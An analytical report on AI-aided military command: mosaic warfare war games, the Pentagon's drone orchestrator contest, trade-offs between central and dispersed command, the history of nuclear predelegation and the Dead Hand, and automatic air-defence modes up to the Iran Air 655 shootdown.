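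The rules also rewarded speed directly. OR/MS Today reports that teams lost up to 40% of their effectiveness for choosing slowly, and that this penalty sometimes caused a larger and better force to lose. In the standard square-law attrition equations, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. A 40% penalty would therefore cancel a numerical advantage of up to 29%, since 0.6 × 1.29² is about 1. The 2020 account of the games does not mention the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty applied in the third game. Where it did apply, a faster team's win is partly a result of the rules.

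### Games with a live enemy

Marine Corps University and DARPA ran games in which people played both sides. *Mosaic Warfare* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019) describes twelve in which a Marine battalion, outnumbered five to one, had to delay an enemy brigade. Six used an ordinary force and six used a mosaic force that was half uncrewed. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so these games are not an independent check on it.

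In the mosaic games, drones circled the enemy and attacked in pulses. Each time, the enemy lost key systems and broke into smaller groups. Jensen and Paschkewitz give no comparable results for the ordinary force. Each game also had different players, who could account for some of the difference.

A second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour fights for a city, between teams of two to five officers. These small teams had automated planning tools, but they still tended to be overwhelmed when they had more drones and had to manage the radio signals that gave units away. Teams that could not exploit their options went back to conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights for buildings. The successful teams moved fast, but usually along only two lines of advance, and most had an electronic warfare or communications specialist.

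The tournament also showed a problem with confusing the enemy. Some teams copied their headquarters' radio traffic so that the enemy could not find the real one, and this worked well. But other decoys could work only if the opponent noticed the signals, understood them and reported them correctly.

### A simpler test of splitting forces

RAND, another American research organisation, tested the value of small units with a mathematical game called Colonel Blotto. In the game, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

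Suppose there are three battlefields and each side has six points of strength. One side has two large units worth three points each, and the other has six small units worth one each. The side with small units can send four of them to a battlefield picked at random and one to each of the others. The opponent's best reply is to put its large units on two different battlefields. The side with small units then wins two of the three battlefields two-thirds of the time. If both sides had small units, neither would have an advantage.

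Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue found in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (2021) that this advantage shrinks as forces grow. In the example, an opponent with twenty large units instead of two could come close to almost any division of its strength, so smaller units would add little.

The advantage did not shrink when forces had several capabilities whose importance varied by battlefield. If every ship carries one radar, one jammer and ten missiles, a commander who needs only jamming must send the missiles as well. Buying more ships does not change that ratio, but putting each capability on a separate unit lets the commander send only the jammers.

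RAND's *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020) adds that splitting a force makes it more robust to random failures only when resources are scarce. So the case for small units is strongest for a small force, such as the few units a cut-off captain can still reach.

Both players in a Blotto game commit their forces at the same moment, so neither gains by deciding faster. The game therefore supports the argument about options but not the one about speed. It also leaves out the work of coordinating the separate forces, which RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) covers by simulating individual units. In the simulation, splitting a force sped up attacks on simple targets, but for targets that needed several capabilities together, the benefit depended on good coordination.

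### Choosing from a menu

Clark and colleagues say that people keep command because they set the tasks and approve the plan. But the controller selects which plans they see, and in the war games it showed them three. If each of 30 units can go to one of three tasks or stay in reserve, there are 4³⁰ possible assignments, or about a billion billion.

The number of plans a commander sees matters less than whether she can get one that reflects what she wants. Human staffs also show commanders only a few plans, and the staff in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment wrote three. Suppose a commander wants to keep the fighting out of a town, but the controller's score doesn't account for towns, and its three highest-scoring plans all send forces through that town. If she notices, she can add a limit and run the controller again, but she may never notice if she sees only lists of units and a score.

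The players had some real control. They could change the priorities, the acceptable risk and the mix of crewed and uncrewed units, and they learned how the controller worked by watching its proposals change. But a player who rejected every proposal could not write her own plan. She had to revise the task and try again, because the organisers wanted to stop players from returning to predictable habits. Where the time penalty applied, a second attempt could also weaken her forces.

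The players had even less ability to judge the plans. Some asked how a proposed force would fight, but the controller could not explain this. Players tended to compare plans by an overall score that, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, was not a true measure of capability. The designers had prepared for players to reject the controller's advice and were surprised by how readily they accepted it. Some players thought the controller had features it lacked, which looks like automation bias.

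In these games, people kept command of the aims but had only weak control over the means. That may be acceptable when the choice is between two similar drones. It is less acceptable when one plan would damage a town and another would not, because that choice also involves the aims. CSBA could have tested the players' judgement by secretly including a plan that broke their instructions and counting how often they rejected it.

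A real controller could explain more, and Clark and colleagues recommend that it show the planned movements, the communications each plan needs and the importance of each unit. Secrecy will limit these explanations. DARPA's *ACK* describes a decision aid with a similar marketplace of bids, in which units can offer an effect without revealing how they would achieve it. That protects secret methods, but a commander who accepts an offer to blind a radar may not know whether the same attack would cut off a hospital's power. The Air Force used the aid in a live demonstration in 2020, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

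### Fuel, distance and money

Small units carry little fuel and often cannot reach a distant war by themselves. Larger ships and aircraft have to carry them there, or the force has to store them nearby in advance, and an enemy can attack the carriers and the stores. Longer-range drones have no crew to repair them. Clark and colleagues therefore expect a force to need larger numbers, and units that it can recover, resupply automatically or accept losing.

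Supply was easier in the war games than it might be in practice. The games lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so the traditional units could mostly supply themselves. Guam, a likely base for American forces in a war over Taiwan, is about 1,500 nautical miles away.

The mosaic force in the games cost about $100 billion, out of a projected $2.3 trillion in procurement up to 2035. Clark and colleagues would keep most large units, partly because small ones cannot carry staffs or stay on station for long. Buying the small ones may also be awkward, because the Pentagon usually buys to fill a specific gap, whereas a mosaic force would be assembled from whatever is available. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) recommended simulating the acquisition process to find the bottlenecks.

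### From mosaic to orchestrator

The Pentagon has since pursued several parts of the idea, mostly under other names. Its Replicator programme tried to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly but missed an important delivery goal in August 2025. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is essentially a rebranding, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Purchases have continued, and *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a later competition. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, intended to fly with crewed fighters, resemble the mosaic example of a fighter directing a group of drones.

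Commanders cannot spare a soldier to fly each drone, so the Pentagon also wants something like the mosaic controller. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a mixed fleet (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The Decoder reported that the contest would last six months and that later phases would include finding and engaging targets. By 19 November the Pentagon had reported progress but had not released the results, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

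When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). That is close to the mosaic argument, although he was talking about how the military buys and improves equipment as well as how it fights.

The orchestrator may not be a mosaic controller. Its announced job is to carry out a commander's intent, and it is unclear whether the commander would see alternative plans or just one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest began, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The controller in the CSBA games could not have met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the orchestrator is also supposed to work for an ordinary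 service member without special training, whereas in the urban tournament even small teams of officers struggled unless they had a specialist.

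## Can a central commander aided by AI act faster than dispersed units?

In mosaic warfare, planning software goes to whichever commander can still communicate with the units, even a captain. A general could instead use the same software to run the whole war from one headquarters.

### Networks before AI

In the 1990s, American officers already expected computer networks to speed up command. *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) brought the idea to a wide naval readership. According to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, as summarised by the military communications association AFCEA, a well-networked force shares more information, so its units understand the situation in the same way. They can then coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which the theory calls self-synchronisation, and their commanders can act sooner.

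The standard definition of network-centric warfare, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, lists both "increased speed of command" and "a degree of self-synchronization" among the benefits. But such a network lets a platoon and a general each see what the other sees, and the theory did not determine which of them would act on that information.

T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected that Cebrowski and Garstka had supported their claims with studies of business. He doubted the comparison, as the title of his *War Isn't A Rational Business* suggests. An enemy in war may jam a force's reports, which a retailer's rivals do not usually do to its stock reports.

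### What the centre can do better

Suppose there are ten batteries with one missile each, each of which can reach any of the same ten launchers. If each battery picks a launcher at random, they will attack only 6.5 of the ten on average, because two or three missiles will go to some launchers and none to others. A commander who can see all the batteries and launchers can assign one missile to each launcher.

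A central commander can also save interceptors for later. An officer defending a port has good reason to fire two interceptors at every incoming missile, but may not know that an airfield 300 km away will need those interceptors tomorrow. Human staffs have always struggled to weigh such demands across a theatre because there are too many units to follow. Software can merge the units' reports and keep reassigning weapons as the situation changes.

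*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command mainly to the long distances and high speeds of nineteenth-century war. Better communications also weaken this original reason for it, which fits Hill and Niemi's expectation that control will move up the hierarchy.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a further reason to centralise because it doubts its own officers. Since 2015, according to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), its leaders have complained of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software that drafts decisions at headquarters would reduce the PLA's dependence on such officers.

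Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found signs of the PLA's interest in central control in more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests it published in 2023 and 2024. One asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests sought networks that would let platforms and individual soldiers cooperate directly, so the PLA's interest is not limited to central control. Many of the requests had small budgets, and the documents do not show which systems worked or entered service.

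Chinese military writers generally describe AI as supporting the commander. PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, prefers that people plan and AI execute, The Week (2025) reported. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* found that PLA researchers saw an AI battlefield command system as the next step, but a distant one. The mood may have become more urgent since. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that a PLA Daily commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran said AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

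### Staffs built around AI agents

American proposals start from the size of headquarters. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue that staffs organised on lines Napoleon would recognise are too slow, and that a few officers working with AI agents could replace them. An agent here is software that pursues a goal through several steps, such as checking ammunition stocks and then revising a plan of attack. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three designs:

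- In the Networked Staff, each section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a small human team and gets its own agent. The agents pass work to one another and the people review it. The design fails if the links between agents break.
- In the Relational Staff, rival teams of agents each produce a complete plan within seconds, and the commander chooses. One team might plan to defend a valley while another plans a pre-emptive strike. The design depends heavily on the commander's ability to ask good questions.
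- In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works with a planning agent. Other agents keep checking the plan against supplies, readiness and enemy movements, and the team revises it continually.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff came out best of three designs in blockade, missile campaign and landing scenarios based on Chinese doctrine. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated the designs, so the result shows which description these language models preferred and cannot show how real staffs would perform. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military.

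Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College in which one team asked Scale AI's Donovan system for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on the team's resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and Donovan was running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They conclude that AI agents do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs.

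If agent staffs do work, they could support either centralized or dispersed command. A general could use one to direct more units. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London suggests in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* that a forward commander could use one to plan an operation that once needed a large headquarters. The need for a large planning staff would then no longer be a reason to keep decisions at the top.

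### What the centre misses

Large headquarters are easy to find. Jensen's American University article *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* includes an image of the electronic emissions from an American brigade training in California, and the command posts are the brightest areas. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a command post of tents, vehicles and antennas survives for "minutes" on the front in Ukraine.

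A bunker deep inside China would be much safer, and much of the PLA's network runs through underground fibre-optic cables, which are hard to jam. But ships and aircraft need radio. The PLA itself plans to attack an enemy's radio links under a doctrine called system destruction warfare. Software can protect some traffic, for example by rerouting messages around a destroyed relay or holding back video so that target coordinates get through.

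A headquarters also lacks information that nobody thinks to report. A sergeant may know that the green lorry behind the school belongs to a baker, but she has no reason to mention it until software at headquarters labels the lorry a missile carrier. By then, the order to attack may already be on its way. More sensors would not necessarily help, because more images of the lorry might not show who owns it.

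In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) want AI to support delegation. Detailed data would go up to headquarters for analysis, and only short, relevant guidance would come down. A captain, for example, would learn that an armoured column had stopped three kilometres away, then decide what to do about it. Matei and Reed admit that the same data could tempt senior leaders to involve themselves in every tactical decision. Each decision would then have to wait in a queue for those leaders' attention.

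A central commander's mistakes affect more units at once. Suppose ten officers each have a 10% chance of misidentifying a target, and their mistakes are independent. A central system has a 5% chance, but applies the same judgement to all ten targets. The officers make one mistake on average and the system makes half a mistake, so the system does better on average. But one time in twenty it gets all ten wrong, which would almost never happen to the officers. An army that can absorb a few bad strikes but not ten at once might reasonably prefer the officers.

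### Comparing the delays

Suppose an officer on the spot needs 60 seconds to decide and a central AI needs 5. If the report takes 10 seconds to reach the AI and the order takes 10 seconds to come back, the central process takes 25 seconds in total, 35 fewer than the officer needs.

Now suppose some attempts to communicate fail, and each failure costs 120 seconds before the unit can try again. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, there are (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success, so the centre's average time in seconds is

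25 + 120 × (1 − p)/p

If 90% of attempts succeed, the centre takes 38 seconds on average. At about 77% it takes as long as the officer, and at 50% it takes 145 seconds. These figures treat the report and the order as a single attempt. If each can fail separately, and each failure adds the same delay as before, the centre is faster than the officer only when more than about 87% of messages get through.

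The averages do not show the difference in reliability. If the centre answers in 25 seconds 77% of the time and takes 145 seconds or more otherwise, it is in time for 77% of targets, whether they are exposed for 40 seconds or 90. The officer never answers within 40 seconds but always does within 90.

The example also compares a person with a machine. The centre's five seconds leave no time for a general to consider the recommendation, and if the general took 35 seconds to approve it, the centre would lose its lead even with perfect links. If the officer on the spot had the same software and let it decide, it would answer in five seconds, with no messages to lose. An army therefore has at least three options: a person on the spot, a central system, or a machine on the spot. The machine on the spot is fastest, as Payne argued.

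The centre can be faster if its computers are better. A warehouse of servers can run models too large for a vehicle, and if the vehicle's computer needed 40 seconds for the same problem, the centre would be 15 seconds faster. That advantage is shrinking for some tasks. One company told Breaking Defense that a single person with a laptop, a satellite terminal and a battery pack can now run image recognition from a pickup truck. With equal software, the centre will always be slower on a single decision because its messages have to travel. The argument for central command must then be that it makes better decisions or coordinates more of them.

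### Which decisions suit which level

How much the centre's advantages matter depends on the time available and on where the necessary information is.

| Decision | Time available | Information needed | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing scarce interceptors among bases | Hours or days | Stocks and threats across the theatre | Centre |
| Defending a ship from a missile | Seconds | The ship's own radar | The ship, often its software |
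| Searching for mobile launchers | Minutes to hours | Reports from many sensors, plus local detail | Mixed |
| Avoiding two strikes on one target | Seconds to minutes | What nearby units intend to do | Centre, or the units themselves if they can talk |

A headquarters can divide interceptors among ships in advance and let each ship decide when to fire them. Its slowness would then matter little, and the ships would not need a working link to headquarters to fire.

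Searching calls for both central and local decisions because the centre can see which areas nobody has covered, but a drone crew that glimpses a launcher must follow it at once. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) tested a related task, in which simulated agents had to spread out over an area they could only partly observe while staying in contact. Three centrally planned methods succeeded reliably. Three of the four decentralised methods were unreliable because their agents lost contact or got stuck in poor positions. The fourth was competitive with the best central planners and sometimes needed fewer agents. Units can therefore organise themselves successfully, but only if the method they use is well designed.

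### What the experiments found

Few studies directly compare command structures under attack, and the most relevant one is a simulation without people. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), four simulated defenders protected an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Language models controlled both sides. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned a task to each defender. In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks and an automatic auction assigned them. In the independent team, the defenders made the same kind of bids but chose tasks without an auction.

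| | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which an intruder got in, excluding those with false reports | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| Change with limited radio range | +18 points | −2 points | +12 points |
| Change when messages failed in bursts | +10 points | 0 | +8 points |
| Change when one defender sent false reports | +12 points | +5 points | +3 points |

The consensus team's overall lead is solid, but the difference between the commander and independent teams could easily be chance, as could most of the changes in the lower rows. The clearest change is the commander team's 18-point rise with limited radio range, where only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. In the worked example, a 61% success rate would give the centre an average of 102 seconds.

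The auction helped mainly by stopping defenders from duplicating one another's work. On a perfect network, at least two independent defenders were committed to the same task in 68% of checks, while the consensus team never duplicated work. With limited radio range, the consensus team duplicated work in 27% of checks. Units can therefore get some of the coordination that a headquarters offers without having one, as long as they can communicate with one another.

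The commander also failed because it rarely sent anyone to scout, a problem unrelated to its links. It chose scouting for only 16 of 39,077 tasks, and intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the consensus team. This may reflect a weak model more than central command itself. With a stronger model, intruders beat the commander team in 8 of 60 games on a perfect network, down from 15, and in 4 of 60 with false reports, down from 22. Ullah and colleagues report no test of the stronger model with limited radio range, where it would still have to get its orders through.

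The simulation doesn't show whether a central commander or dispersed units would act faster, because the game paused while the models generated their answers, whereas a real intruder would have kept moving. The cheaper model typically took two seconds to answer and the stronger one 5.7, but each answer used only a tenth of a second of game time.

Results from other tasks, none of which involved jamming or enemy fire, are mixed. Ullah and colleagues cite a study of cooperating robots by Chen and colleagues, in which a central planner beat a decentralised team that debated its plans. Hybrid designs did best, and the central planner scaled worst as the number of robots grew. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), teams of AI agents wrote reports on 43 products, with and without a manager agent that could send work back. Teams with this manager used 51.5% more tokens (the units of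 text a model processes) and did no better on any measure of quality. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) ran about 20,800 tasks and concluded that self-organising agents outperform designed structures.

An army could run a more useful test by giving the same AI tools to two brigades. One would have headquarters make its main decisions, and the other would leave them to its companies. Both would fight the same live opponent, first with good communications links and then with jammed ones.

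### Will democracies decentralise better?

Some American analysts expect mission command to give the United States an advantage over China. CSBA argues that China clearly wants a highly centralised system, and that the American habit of delegating may give the United States an edge even if the two sides' technology is equal. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, an American research organisation, told Breaking Defense that political commissars have if anything become more powerful under Xi Jinping. Leaders who fear disloyalty and doubt their officers' competence have reason not to delegate.

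But Chinese doctrine also supports some delegation. Kania describes a PLA that centralises strategy and joint operations while urging front-line commanders to show "subjective initiative". The PLA has also spent a decade training these commanders against realistic opponents, although its own commentators say the five incapables are not fully resolved. Pollpeter says Chinese writers on networked warfare favour giving authority to the lowest levels, but doubts this will happen in practice.

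Mission command comes from Prussia, a monarchy with a powerful king, while American theatre commanders approved targets for squads in Afghanistan, so whether a country is a democracy does not reliably predict how much its army delegates. To delegate, an army needs to trust its junior officers, and a dictatorship can have that trust while a democracy lacks it. The evidence suggests that China's leaders currently trust their junior officers less than America's leaders trust theirs. How either army would behave in combat is harder to judge, since the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

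### Moving authority as conditions change

An army can change its command arrangement during a war. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes that human control should tighten or loosen with the tempo, the uncertainty and the risk of escalation. People would approve each action when the stakes were political, and would supervise machines when events moved too fast for that. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) sets a firmer limit, under which machines would observe, orient and act at their own speed but people would always make the decision.

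Annett's conditions can conflict. If missiles are approaching a ship during a border crisis, the tempo favours letting the ship's software respond, but the risk of escalation favours asking the government. She does not say which condition should take priority, or who holds authority during a handover.

Authority can also shift without anyone ordering it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent gains decision rights when it chooses which sources to consult, because this choice determines what the commander knows. For example, a captain may formally have authority to fire while an agent at headquarters decides which drone images she sees.

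A formal handover over a bad link is dangerous because both levels may believe they are in charge. Headquarters might order a battery to save its missiles for an attack at dawn while the battery's captain, who thinks she is cut off, fires them. Each level might also wait for the other to act. Extra confirmations cannot remove the doubt completely, because the last one sent is always unconfirmed. Headquarters does not know that its message arrived until the captain replies, and the captain does not know that her reply arrived until headquarters confirms it.

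Time limits can at least prevent headquarters and the captain from holding authority at the same time. Suppose the captain sends a message every minute that gives headquarters authority for the next three minutes. Headquarters may give orders until the last message it received expires, and the captain takes over when the last message she sent expires. Her 14:00 message arrives, so headquarters has authority until 14:03. Jamming blocks her 14:01 message, which would have extended this to 14:04, and she stops sending because she hears no reply. Headquarters stops giving orders at 14:03, and she takes over at 14:04.

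This arrangement works only if their clocks agree and the captain ignores any order that arrives late, and it leaves a minute in which neither of them may fire. A battery saving its missiles for dawn could probably accept that, but a ship with 29 seconds to stop a missile could not, so it would need to keep authority over its own defence throughout.

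## What happened when authority to fire was granted in advance?

Predelegation means giving permission to act in advance, such as authorizing a captain before any attack to defend the ship without asking. The practice is much older than AI. Governments used to send naval captains to sea with orders for what to do while out of reach, as Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*.

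Granting authority to fire in advance saves the time it would take to ask for permission, but it leaves the final judgement to whoever or whatever later checks whether the leader's written conditions are met. That may be a general, a major at a remote airbase or a gun's radar.

### Eisenhower's conditions

In 1955 a panel of scientists told President Eisenhower that missiles with nuclear warheads would bring down slow Soviet bombers almost every time. But this would require "a doctrine of instant use" once someone had confirmed a hostile act, as Edelman (2026) reports in *The Three-Body Problem*. An exercise that June exposed serious delays in communication among senior officials. On 19 April 1956 Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence, and detailed procedures followed in December, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief,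 Atlantic*.

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader permission to use nuclear weapons, which covered retaliation and the defence of American forces abroad. Officials took more than two years to turn it into instructions, partly because he kept tightening the wording. He thought that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the document, according to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

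A commander could use this authority only under two conditions. There had to be an attack of a listed kind, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a major assault on a large American force. The situation also had to be too urgent to allow "a specific decision by the President", in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which went to the head of the bomber force, Strategic Air Command (SAC). The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. A February 1957 draft, which Wellerstein (2020) describes in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, also ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and limited their number and size to what was necessary.

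Advance permission to fire was broadest where the targets were military and far from cities. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtained many of the documents, describes how the permission varied.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or a submarine is about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
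| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad, and the president is out of reach or there is no time | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and the president is out of reach | The head of SAC orders an attack on Soviet territory |

The second row left a large gap because, as Burr points out, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first, on his own authority.

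The communications condition was also weaker than it looks. An Atlantic commander who lost contact had to try every available means of finding out whether an attack had occurred, but if he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Suppose ordinary faults cause an outage that those checks cannot explain once in 100 days, and the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 10,000. Only about 1% of unexplained outages would be caused by an attack. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 100, about half would be. Eisenhower insisted on a stricter standard, that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

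### Outages in the Pacific

Admiral Harry Felt commanded American forces in the Pacific, where links to headquarters failed for part of every day. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised Felt as a RAND analyst and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said Felt had delegated his authority to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, who delegated it further down. *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017) quotes him as saying communications later improved "but the delegations never changed".

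Felt had a practical reason to delegate. If an attack on Hawaii had cut him off from his ships and bases, they could not have used an authority that only he held. But each added level multiplies the number of people who judge whether the conditions have been met. If seven commanders each authorise five subordinates, and each of those authorises five more, 217 people hold the authority. A condition that Eisenhower had meant for a catastrophe was also met somewhere in the Pacific on most days. This largely removed one of the two safeguards, though the officers there still had to believe an attack was under way.

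At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg met a major who had 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, according to the 1977 press report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. The major believed he could send the planes off if he thought they were in danger. They were supposed to circle at a rendezvous point and return unless they were ordered to attack. Ellsberg asked what they would do if they heard nothing. The major thought most would come back, but added that if one went ahead, they might as well all go, Ellsberg recalled in NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023).

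Declassified papers support the account of Eisenhower's instructions, but the evidence for Felt's delegation is Ellsberg's testimony. In December 1958, Eisenhower had specifically worried about commanders passing the authority down without his approval. Ellsberg is more credible because he publicly described the presidential authorisation two decades before the government released documents confirming it, but this does not prove his claims about the lower levels. He also told NPR that there was no procedure for cancelling an attack order once crews had authenticated it. The Atlantic instructions, however, told commanders to warn crewed forces that they might be recalled. The Pacific may have worked differently, or nobody may have turned that warning into a usable message.

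### Renewal under Kennedy and Johnson

President Kennedy learned of the arrangement before he took office, when an Eisenhower aide showed him a booklet that included it (Burr, 2025). McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

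Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned against predelegation in January 1963. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Johnson did. During that year's election campaign Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

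McNamara's reversal is easier to understand given the alternatives. If a bomb on Washington could prevent the whole arsenal from being used, an enemy would have a reason to drop one. Feaver and Geers point out that the legal line of succession might move too slowly, and that passing command automatically down the military hierarchy could leave several people each thinking they were in charge. Predelegation at least let the president set the conditions. But it also required commanders to hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so preventing them from breaking the rules depended on discipline rather than technical locks.

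Instructions written in advance could also lead commanders to attack a country that had done nothing. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond against only one of those countries and would keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

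It is unclear whether or when the American arrangements ended. Feaver and Geers cite a reported plan to revoke at least some of them in 1976, while Blair (1993), a former missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought that variants had lasted until at least the mid-1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president has sole authority over nuclear use today, but this does not rule out advance permission, because Eisenhower also had sole authority and used it to grant such permission.

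### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of the checking. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack destroyed the leadership and the normal command links. This much is well established. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defence ministry's website for the system's existence, and the head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. The ministry dates its introduction to 1986. An article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who made it work, gives the date as 1985 and calls the system "partially automatic" (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

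The Dead Hand system's decision process is known only from unofficial accounts. According to *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground and so a weak source, the system first looked for signs of a nuclear strike and then checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and nothing more happened for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Special missiles would then broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving forces. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that AI software is at the centre of the system.

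If the bunker account is right, Perimeter only determined who could launch, much as the American instructions did when a commander lost contact. Blair noticed the resemblance and called predelegation America's own version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". He said the American triggers were lost communications together with signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Requiring both is much safer than relying on lost communications alone, because an ordinary radio fault can cut off contact but would not produce signs of a nuclear explosion.

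### The automatic modes of air defence

No nuclear commander ever used these permissions in war. Air-defence crews have used theirs many times, with conventional weapons.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missiles. Before a fight, the crew enters rules that define a threat by measurements such as speed, height, course and distance. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes four Aegis settings. In three, a person must act before the ship fires a missile. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at anything that fits the rules unless the crew stops it.

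Phalanx is a ship's last-resort gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, it detects an object, calculates whether it is heading for the ship, fires up to 75 rounds a second and checks whether the object is still coming. Patriot, a land-based missile system, can either wait for an operator's approval or fire unless the operator intervenes.

Leaving these modes off can be fatal. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's officers had permission to defend themselves but did not act in time, and the Phalanx, which could have helped, was on standby. The United States then revised the rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for the other side to fire first.

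### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on the plane.

According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The rules on self-defence gave him authority to engage. He also told his superior what he intended, and the superior agreed, provided that the ship gave a warning first. The ship sent warnings on distress frequencies, and the airliner did not answer. Rogers and his superior both approved the shot, and Aegis was not firing automatically.

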